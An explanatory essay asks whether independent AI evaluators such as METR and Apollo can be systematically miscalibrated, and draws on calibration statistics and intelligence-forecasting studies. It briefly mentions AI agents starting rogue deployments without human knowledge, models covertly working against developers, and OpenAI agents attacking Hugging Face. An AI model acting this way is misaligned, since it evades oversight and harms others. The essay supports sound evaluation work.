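# Can an independent AI evaluator still be systematically miscalibrated?

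## What calibration means for an AI evaluator, and what independence protects

An AI evaluator tests artificial intelligence models to find out what they can do and how much harm they could cause. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do a lot of this testing themselves, although they have a financial interest in the results. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the AI companies that test models or review the companies' safety claims, can avoid that conflict of interest. Much of the argument about them in 2026 concerned their independence: who pays them, what the companies let them see, and whether they can publish unfavourable findings. How often their judgments turn out right is a separate question, because an evaluator with no obligations to any company could still be wrong in the same direction year after year.

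### Who the evaluators are and what they deliver

The best known of them is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It examines whether developers are on track to lose control of their agents. Apollo Research studies a narrower danger, that a model might covertly work against its developers' intentions. Governments also have evaluators, usually called safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

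These bodies deliver a mixture of measurements, verbal judgments about risk, and forecasts, and METR's work in 2026 includes all three. In November it published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which included a measurement of progress in model capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the same day, METR gave a verbal judgment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it "plausible" that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

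METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four companies, examined "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It forecast that the robustness of such deployments would increase substantially "in the coming months".

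### Calibration, discrimination and systematic error

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten models an 80% chance of passing a certain test by the end of the year. If eight pass, the evaluator is well calibrated on that set, and if only five pass, it is overconfident. Ten forecasts are only a hint, though, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer passes about one time in thirty by bad luck, even if the results were unrelated. An evaluator is underconfident if it gives ten events a 60% chance each and nine happen.

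The same idea applies to ranges. If an evaluator publishes many 95% intervals, about 95% of them should contain the true value.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who knows that half of all models pass the test can say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated, without telling anyone which models will pass. That person lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. An evaluator can also discriminate perfectly and still be miscalibrated. Suppose it says 60% for each of the five models that go on to pass and 40% for each of the five that fail. It has separated the two groups perfectly, but its probabilities are far too close to 50%.

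The Brier score combines both qualities in one figure. Write down 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability, oᵢ the outcome and N the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. In the first example, with ten forecasts at 80% and five passes, each pass adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64. The overconfident evaluator's average is therefore 0.34, worse than if it had forecast 50% every time.

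To see where a bad score comes from, group the forecasts by the probability stated. The score then splits exactly:

Brier score = calibration gap − discrimination + uncertainty

The calibration gap is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over forecasts. Discrimination is the squared difference between each group's share and the overall share, averaged the same way. Uncertainty depends only on the events. If half of them happen, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The overconfident evaluator scores 0.09 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.34. The timid one scores 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.16, all of it from the calibration gap. It could reach a perfect score without learning anything new about AI, by moving its stated probabilities all the way to 0 or 1.

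Systematic error leans in one direction and does not average out. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half of the time. If the true horizon is ten hours, five evaluators who estimate 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 hours are mostly wrong individually, but their average is 10. Five who estimate 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 hours agree more closely, but their average is 7, and adding a sixth evaluator with the same bias would not help. When evaluators are wrong on the same cases in the same direction, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is no longer good evidence that they are right.

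A published margin of error may not cover this. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9 when METR tried alternative ways of doing the analysis, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Some reasonable methods therefore produce estimates that fall below that interval. METR openly wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. That wider range is more useful to readers, because the narrower one holds only if the chosen method is sound.

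### The parts of independence

An evaluator is independent if the company it assesses has no influence over its funding, access, conclusions or publication. In 2026, most evaluators were independent in some of these respects but not others.

Financial independence is the best protected kind. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. METR reported in its *Updates* that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need a company's fee to survive. It does use large amounts of free tokens (in effect, free use of the companies' models). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that began a pilot with OpenAI late in the year, has a similar arrangement. It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot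 with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Free computing creates a weaker dependence than a salary, but losing it would still affect an evaluator whose experiments run on a company's tokens.

Access varies much more. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

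In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, but the access OpenAI then gave was narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that analyses the internal workings of models. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. It may ask for more, and OpenAI must approve its staff. Transluce says outright that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that it has six people at OpenAI for four months, and that they may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale,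 complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that employees are the people who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's complaint is partly about accuracy. An evaluator who cannot talk to the engineer who knows where a test goes wrong may repeat the company's mistake in good faith. But an evaluator with a narrow scope can still have real freedom within it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms under which METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model improves by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run.

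Control of conclusions is harder to see from outside, and the most useful evidence comes from METR's account of its pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. However, METR also disclosed that any company could have left silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company took part and then withdrew, though nothing suggests that one did. If companies with embarrassing results are the likeliest to leave, a silent exit option will bias a series of such reports towards reassurance, even when every sentence in them is accurate.

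METR wrote that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected its judgment calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt that. Leaving out claims one cannot defend is ordinary good practice, but it would become a problem for calibration if METR held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, because the omissions would then all favour the companies.

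The right to publish is largely secure for conclusions but much weaker for the evidence behind them. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, for the French site Clubic, that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports. Anthropic can demand redactions, however, and it used that right heavily in the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and mattered.

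OpenAI's terms are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the full version of its findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

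In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that if evaluators reported only a high-level verdict after investigating a company, outsiders could hardly tell whether the investigation had been any good. Published evidence lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators. Redaction therefore does harm even when it changes no conclusion, because it removes one of the few ways to catch an honest mistake.

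Evaluators have begun to standardise how they report these terms. Transluce will document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Such documentation helps readers judge how freely the evaluator could work, but it doesn't show how the evaluator's earlier judgments turned out. To measure that, someone would have to collect the old judgments, wait for the outcomes and compute something like a Brier score. The terms Transluce lists for its pilot cover access, pay, staff selection, disputes and publication, but not this kind of scoring.

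### Pressure and shared paradigm

Suppose two evaluators test the same new model. Evaluator A is paid by the company and needs its approval to publish. Evaluator B is funded by donations, can examine anything it likes and answers to nobody. Both use the same 100 tasks and stop the model after an hour on each, as everyone in the field does. The model would complete 70 tasks if it had a day for each, but it completes only 40 within the hour limit. Evaluator B reports all 40, while Evaluator A, wanting next year's contract, finds reasons to disallow five of the successes and reports 35.

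Evaluator A's count is 35 tasks too low, and pressure accounts for five of them. The other 30 come from the shared paradigm, meaning the assumptions, methods and data that separate evaluators have in common, and Evaluator B's independence does not remove those. Suppose that, based on their results, both evaluators give each of ten models a 90% chance of being unable to do some dangerous job, and four of the ten can do it. Evaluator B's Brier score is then 0.33, which is worse than if it had said 50% every time. A government official who reads 35 in one report and 40 in the other may well conclude that an independent body has confirmed the company's figure.

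The numbers are invented, but the field has had a similar case. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with no financial conflicts of interest and full freedom to publish would also have missed it if it had tested only the final version.

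In this instance the shared blind spot arose partly because the companies decided what outsiders could test. So the two problems can't always be separated, and wider access may fix some errors that look purely methodological, though it will not fix all of them. Cotra points out that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator working inside Anthropic would lack them too.

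An evaluator can be independent of a company and still use the same methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI companies, lists "robust methodological independence" among the things that third-party assessments can add. An evaluator supplies that only if its methods differ from the company's and from those of other evaluators. Meanwhile, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, aims to build internationally recognised approaches to measuring advanced AI. Common methods have the benefit of making results comparable between countries, but any flaw in them reaches every institute that adopts them.

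## How accurate intelligence analysts' forecasts have been

Intelligence analysts do a job much like an AI evaluator's. They judge what other people can do and are likely to do, from incomplete evidence, for officials who must act before the facts are known. Governments have employed analysts for generations, but good records of how often they are right are rare. One of the best comes from a small unit of the Canadian government. Its analysts were accurate but less confident than they should have been, contrary to most research on experts.

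### The Canadian scorecard

Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. The behavioural scientist David Mandel writes in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that Barnes gave his analysts a set of terms for uncertainty and assigned each a probability, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". Analysts recorded the numbers in the internal versions of their reports, but the finished reports that officials received included only the words. Barnes had also begun to track how the forecasts turned out, and Mandel offered to do the statistics.

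Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. In a typical forecast, an analyst thought it very unlikely (1 in 10) that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months.

The authors narrowed 3,881 judgments to 1,514 forecasts. About a quarter of the judgments explained past or current events, and another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). Of the remaining 2,315, about 16% had no number because the analyst had used a word such as "could" or "might" that was too vague to translate into a probability. Two subject experts from outside the division then judged whether the events in the other forecasts had happened. They divided the forecasts between them, but both coded the same 50 and agreed on 90% of those. The authors dropped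 the roughly 20% of numbered forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough, along with 48 others that came from teams or lacked data.

About a third of the plain forecasts are missing from the main result, and they may well be the ones the analysts knew least about. Mandel and Barnes checked how much this mattered. The Brier score on the 1,514 forecasts in the main result was 0.074. It rose to 0.090 when they added the ambiguous cases, with outcomes coded as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. It rose to 0.097 when they instead added the forecasts without numbers and treated each as 50%. Both scores are still far better than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%.

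Barnes helped grade his own division by deciding which analysts counted as senior and reviewing the ratings of how hard each forecast had been. That would normally be a reason for suspicion, but outsiders judged the outcomes, and the numerical probabilities dated from before the events. An outside auditor with only the finished reports would have had to guess what each writer meant by "likely".

### Taking the score apart

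The Brier score splits into the three parts introduced earlier: the uncertainty of the events themselves (which Mandel and Barnes call variance), minus discrimination, plus the calibration gap. For the Canadian forecasts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

A variance of 0.240 means that about 40% or about 60% of the events happened. A forecaster who gave that overall share as the probability of every event would also score 0.240. The analysts' discrimination lowered this score by 0.182, or 76%, and their calibration gap raised it by 0.016, for a final score of 0.074. Perfect calibration would have lowered the final score only to 0.058, so most of the analysts' success came from distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

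The analysts distinguished very well between events that would happen and events that would not. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Senior analysts distinguished between the two better than junior analysts did.

The calibration gap is an average of squared differences. Its square root, which is easier to interpret, is 12.7 percentage points. Most of this error was in one direction, with the analysts' probabilities on average 7.6 points too close to 50%. In Policy Options, Mandel illustrates the unit's good calibration by writing that about 75% of the events given a 75% chance occurred. The correction he and Barnes later fitted to the same data implies a share nearer 90%. Both descriptions are defensible, since 12.7 points is a small error by the standards of the field, but the difference between a one-in-four and a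 one-in-ten chance that an event won't happen might matter to an official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy.

### Why the analysts held back

The Canadian analysts became more underconfident as questions got harder, whereas people usually become overconfident. The median forecast was underconfident by 10.6 points on questions that experts rated harder and by 4.4 points on easier ones. Importance had a smaller effect, with forecasts underconfident by 7.1 points when they mattered more to policy and by 4.4 points otherwise.

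Mandel and Barnes attribute this to a professional norm of caution. An analyst has to defend a forecast to a manager and then to sceptical officials, and an overstatement does the most damage when the question is difficult and the stakes are high. The analysts still committed to a direction, and few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, where no forecast can be badly wrong. But they understated how sure they could be.

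If this reading is right, outside pressure made the analysts' forecasts too cautious. People who ask whether an AI evaluator is independent usually worry about a different danger, that pressure will make its findings flattering.

The study did not measure motive directly, however, and the pattern may have another explanation. For most forecasts, an analyst wrote a draft, a manager reviewed it, and colleagues commented. Suppose two of them start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that justifies 75%. If they compare notes and settle on 75%, they are underconfident, because the two pieces of evidence together justify 90% (each triples the odds, which takes them from 1:1 to 9:1). Important questions probably attract more consultation, so this could produce the same pattern without anyone being cautious.

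### A formula for correcting underconfidence

Because the errors leaned one way, Mandel and Barnes could correct them afterwards. They used a formula that pushes every probability away from 50%:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the original forecast, t is the corrected one, and a sets the strength of the correction. If a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. In terms of odds, the formula simply raises them to the power a. A forecast of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. With a = 2.2, the odds become 3^2.2, or about 11.2 to 1, so the corrected forecast is 11.2 / 12.2, or about 0.92.

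Setting a to 2.2 left the smallest calibration gap of the values tested, which ran from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1. It cut the average deviation from perfect calibration from 12.7% to 4.2%. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.074 to about 0.060, because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order and so leaves discrimination unchanged.

An analyst in the unit could not write "0.92", since the scale had only nine values. Mandel and Barnes therefore rounded each corrected forecast to the nearest value on the scale:

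| Analyst's forecast | Formula with a = 2.2 | Nearest value on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rounded version does almost as well, with an average deviation of 4.6%, but it turns every "almost certain" into a certainty. That improves the Brier score only if such events happen more than 95% of the time, and a minister who has heard "this will happen" may stop planning for the alternative.

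The published improvement does not show whether the rule would work on new forecasts, because the authors chose *a* on the same 1,514 forecasts that they used to measure the benefit. One of the values they tried was 1, which means no correction, so the best value could not have scored worse than leaving the forecasts alone. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022) makes the same point about its own method. The method is guaranteed to improve calibration when it is fitted and tested on the same data, so that improvement is weak evidence that it would work on new data.

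With one adjustable number and 1,514 forecasts, overfitting is probably a small problem. The bigger risk is that the forecasters change. These were 15 people under one management, writing about one part of the world. New staff might be bolder, and the same staff might become bolder after learning that they had been timid. The forecasts are public in the dataset *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), so anyone could fit the number on half of them and test it on the other half. Fitting it on the early years and testing it on the later ones would be more convincing, though the dataset's description does not list the date of each forecast among its contents.

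Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, report a mathematical result that casts doubt on whether anyone can recalibrate probabilities from a calibration curve at all. Suppose one of three candidates must win, and an analyst gives them chances of 60%, 25% and 15%. The formula turns these into about 71%, 8% and 2%, which add up to only 81%. Rescaling them to total 100% would give probabilities that no longer follow the rule that the data supported.

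Mandel and Barnes warn that other agencies should study their own forecasts before adopting the correction. They add that officials who know a source is underconfident may already be adjusting for it mentally, in which case the forecasts would be corrected twice.

### Tetlock's experts and the difficulty of the questions

Before the Canadian study, the best-known evidence on expert forecasting came from psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over almost twenty years. According to an online chapter about the book, *Expert Political judgment*, each participant usually rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government retaining, losing or strengthening its position after the next election.

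Tetlock's experts did badly, especially when they felt sure. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not. Tetlock called the experts "pretty seriously overconfident" in Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Even his best performers' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' forecasts.

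In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) do not accept that the two results conflict, because they consider the studies too different to compare. Tetlock's experts answered anonymously and often forecast five years ahead or more. In the Canadian study, 59% of the forecasts ran for less than six months and 96% for less than a year, and the analysts had to defend them to their managers. More than half of the individual forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, where 0 is perfect. Experts had labelled 55% of the questions "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers object that they did so after the outcomes were known and with no clear standard of comparison.

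The variance of 0.240 shows that the events were split fairly evenly between those that happened and those that did not, but they could still have been very easy to predict. For example, if someone asks a forecaster on alternate days whether the sun will rise tomorrow and whether it will fail to rise, the outcomes have the maximum variance of 0.25, yet the forecaster should get a perfect score of zero.

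Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, addressed the objection with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. This time they translated verbal probabilities into numbers. They could code 2,013 forecasts, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. To test whether easy topics explained the result, they compared key judgments, the conclusions a report presents as authoritative, with the other forecasts and found them equally accurate. They also reasoned that analysts would be most certain about easy questions, but forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% discriminated less well than those in between.

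These tests weaken the objection but do not remove it. Both compare one part of the unit's output with another, so they cannot show how hard the whole set was by an outside standard. The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were too imprecise to code. Even with all of those counted as 50%, the unit did much better than guessing, but a good average does not solve the problem for an official who receives a report in which nearly half the forecasts cannot be scored.

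Other groups of officials have done much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, with questions mostly about current facts. Statements they thought 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical participant would have done better by answering 50% throughout. Applying the Canadian formula would make their overconfidence worse, since it would turn their 90% into 99%.

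Part of the gap is probably because the officials in Friedman's survey gave quick answers, while the Canadian analysts wrote considered reports that other people checked. The officials also had to answer whatever the survey asked, whereas the analysts largely chose what to forecast and could leave out an election if they had nothing useful to say about it. Finished analysis is not always well calibrated, though. Friedman notes that American estimates on nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from American intelligence reports with those of a prediction market, and the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth.

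### Why reviewing past work is not enough

The Canadian unit could discover its bias only because someone had tracked its accuracy. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and found that most intelligence organisations do not track theirs. These organisations therefore do not know how accurate their forecasts are or in which direction they are biased. Mandel and Irwin also found that accuracy suffers substantially when readers interpret words like "likely" in their own way, so a unit can be well calibrated by its own records and still mislead the people it serves.

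Intelligence agencies usually study their mistakes by reviewing a case and drawing lessons from it. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) argues that these reviews often teach the wrong lessons when nobody scores the forecasts against what happened. It notes that experts in many fields overrate their own judgment and misremember their forecasts in ways that hide their errors. Tetlock found that experts' recollections of their own probabilities drifted by 10 to 15 points towards the actual outcome. For example, someone who said 60% might remember saying 70% if the event occurred and 50% if it did not. Vague language makes this easier, because an analyst who wrote that something "may occur" can sincerely recall having expected either result. People also look harder for evidence that their methods worked than for evidence that they failed.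 An office that reviews itself without scoring its forecasts will conclude that it forecasts well and see no reason to change, and if it changes anyway, it will not be able to tell whether the change helped.

Lehner and colleagues point to professions whose members regularly review difficult cases and still misjudge their own accuracy. Police interrogators, for example, are confident that they can tell when a suspect is lying, but in experiments they do no better than untrained students.

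They then tried a way of scoring reports that contain no numbers. Five people read each forecast and wrote down the probability its wording conveyed to them. For one sentence about outside powers and violence in Iraq, their answers ranged from 70% to 85%, close enough together to be averaged. Subject experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged what had happened. The test covered 144 forecasts in ten reports, eight from commercial publishers and two from the American intelligence community. The reports did respectably, though they were slightly overconfident overall. Of the 34 events that readers put at 80%, 28 occurred, as did seven of the 15 they put at 60%.

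Drawing on a large body of research on other experts, the three specialists in judgment who wrote the paper had predicted that analysts would suffer from a "robust illusion of forecasting accuracy". The forecasts turned out better than that, which they admitted was a little embarrassing. The 144 scored forecasts were enough to put their prediction in doubt, but ten reports cannot settle the matter, and decent forecasts do not prove that the analysts knew how good their forecasts were.

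More recently, Manger and van der Weide (2025), in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*, tested whether ratings of analysts' procedure could substitute for accuracy scores. They rated 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces against American standards for analytic work, such as clear argument and attention to alternatives. Better-rated assessments tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation was only 0.36 in magnitude, and roughly a quarter of the successful predictions came from poorly rated work. They also found no significant link between accuracy and how well an assessment described its sources or considered alternatives. Trainees' coursework is limited evidence about professionals, but if the pattern holds more widely, readers can learn only a little about an assessor's accuracy by checking that it followed good procedure.

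### What carries over to AI evaluators

An AI evaluator can use the same methods as these studies by attaching a number to each forecast, having outsiders judge the outcomes and counting what it leaves out. But it should not assume that it shares the Canadian analysts' bias. Those analysts worked carefully for demanding readers and were underconfident, while Lehner and colleagues found slight overconfidence in the ten reports they examined. Nobody can tell in advance which group an AI evaluator resembles.

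The Canadian unit also had about 100 scored forecasts per analyst, an advantage that AI evaluators mostly lack. For forecasts near 75%, an evaluator would need about 130 separate outcomes to distinguish a bias of 7.6 points clearly from luck, and few publish nearly that many forecasts with clear outcomes.

Most outcomes of the Canadian forecasts were known within a year. Some questions about AI resolve just as fast, such as whether the next model will pass a particular test, but the most important ones may not resolve at all. METR agreed in 2026 that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low. A catastrophe would be unlikely whether the risk was 1% or 10%, so its absence would be little evidence of which figure was right. Many safety claims are also conditional on a model trying to evade control or a safeguard failing, and Mandel and Barnes excluded conditional judgments.

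The Canadian analysts' subject was also fairly stable most of the time. Rivalries between states tend to last, so a correction learned from one year's forecasts may also suit the next year's. AI evaluators study systems that companies replace within months, using tests that they must keep rewriting, so a correction learned from older models might be wrong by the time there was enough data to estimate it. But the Canadian study period included the start of the Arab Spring, when uprisings overthrew several governments in the division's region, and an average over 1,514 forecasts cannot show whether the analysts predicted it. Tetlock and Mellers make a related criticism of Brier scores, noting that they penalise a missed disaster no more heavily than a false alarm, even though the public would not acclaim an analyst whose only error was failing to predict World War III.

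Because of that asymmetry, a cautious AI safety evaluator may prefer to overstate danger, whereas cautious Canadian analysts moved their forecasts towards 50%. The evaluator might state a believed risk of 5% as 15%, and one of 70% as 85%. The first change looks like underconfidence and the second like overconfidence, although the motive is the same. The Canadian formula would correct the first but make the second worse, because it moves forecasts away from 50%. An evaluator with this habit would need to score its forecasts of danger separately and correct them with a formula that lowers them all.

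The Canadian practice that would be easiest for an evaluator to adopt is recording probabilities privately, which works even when a company redacts the published report. Barnes's analysts built a usable record by writing down their probabilities before the outcomes were known, even though the officials who read their reports never saw them.

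## What forecasting tournaments show about skilled outsiders

The Canadian analysts largely chose what to forecast, so their questions may have been easy. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write the questions and judge the outcomes, so the forecasters have much less control over the difficulty. Most of the forecasters are also outsiders who don't work for the governments or companies whose actions they predict and have no manager to satisfy. They have been very well calibrated on world politics but have mostly underestimated progress in AI.

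### A tournament of hard questions

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in forecasting world events. Five university-based groups recruited volunteers and sent IARPA daily probabilities. After two years, the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Tetlock and Mellers, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

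IARPA wrote questions that mattered to American policy, had clear criteria and would usually resolve within a year. One was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. IARPA tried to leave out any event that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Easy questions therefore can't explain good scores here, as Tetlock and Mellers suspected they did in the Canadian study. For the same reason, the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts of rare disasters.

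*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the project's data, covering 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. The forecasters were mostly well-educated American men, and many spent several hours a week on the task. They could revise a forecast until the question closed, and each day's forecast counted towards their Brier score. Those who made at least 25 forecasts in a year received $150 to $250 regardless of accuracy, so the reward for accuracy was a high place on a public leaderboard.

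To measure overconfidence, Moore and colleagues took the outcome each forecaster thought most likely and compared the probability the forecaster gave it with how often such outcomes occurred. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The paper's summary reports overconfidence of 3%. Both figures are much smaller than the 9% that an earlier review of research had estimated.

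The forecasters were worst calibrated when they felt surest. They said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, whereas forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. They made many of the wrong forecasts they were certain about soon after a question opened, when they had the least information and the most time to be proved wrong.

### Training, teams and top performers

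Within the tournament, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some of them an hour of training before they started. Trainees learned to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, to use statistical models where appropriate, and to watch for both overconfidence and excess caution. They also took a short quiz, stated how sure they were of each answer and saw how they had done. Team members could share information and criticise one another's reasoning, but did not have to agree on a forecast.

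| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

In this experiment, training reduced overconfidence mainly by making people less sure, while those who worked in teams were right more often. Overconfidence fell to about 1% among people who had both training and teammates. An hour of training halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year, about nine months. An evaluator could train its whole staff in a morning, but the experiment cannot show whether lessons practised on elections and treaties improve forecasts about AI.

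Forecasters in their second or third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, even though they had regularly seen their scores. People who rated themselves more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate on it.

After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, roughly the top 2%, in five teams of 12. These were the original superforecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports their accuracy using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, while trained forecasters on ordinary teams averaged 0.40 and 0.16.

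The superforecasters did not slip back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky in the first. It is harder to tell how much they gained from working together, because the project did not keep a comparison group of top performers working alone. They also put in far more effort, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 on ordinary teams.

Even forecasters with good methods were sometimes surprised. One question, opened in September 2011, was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their forecasts as time passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31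 of untrained people working alone. The low forecasts were still reasonable, since unlikely events sometimes happen. A run of such surprises in the same direction would be better grounds for suspecting miscalibration.

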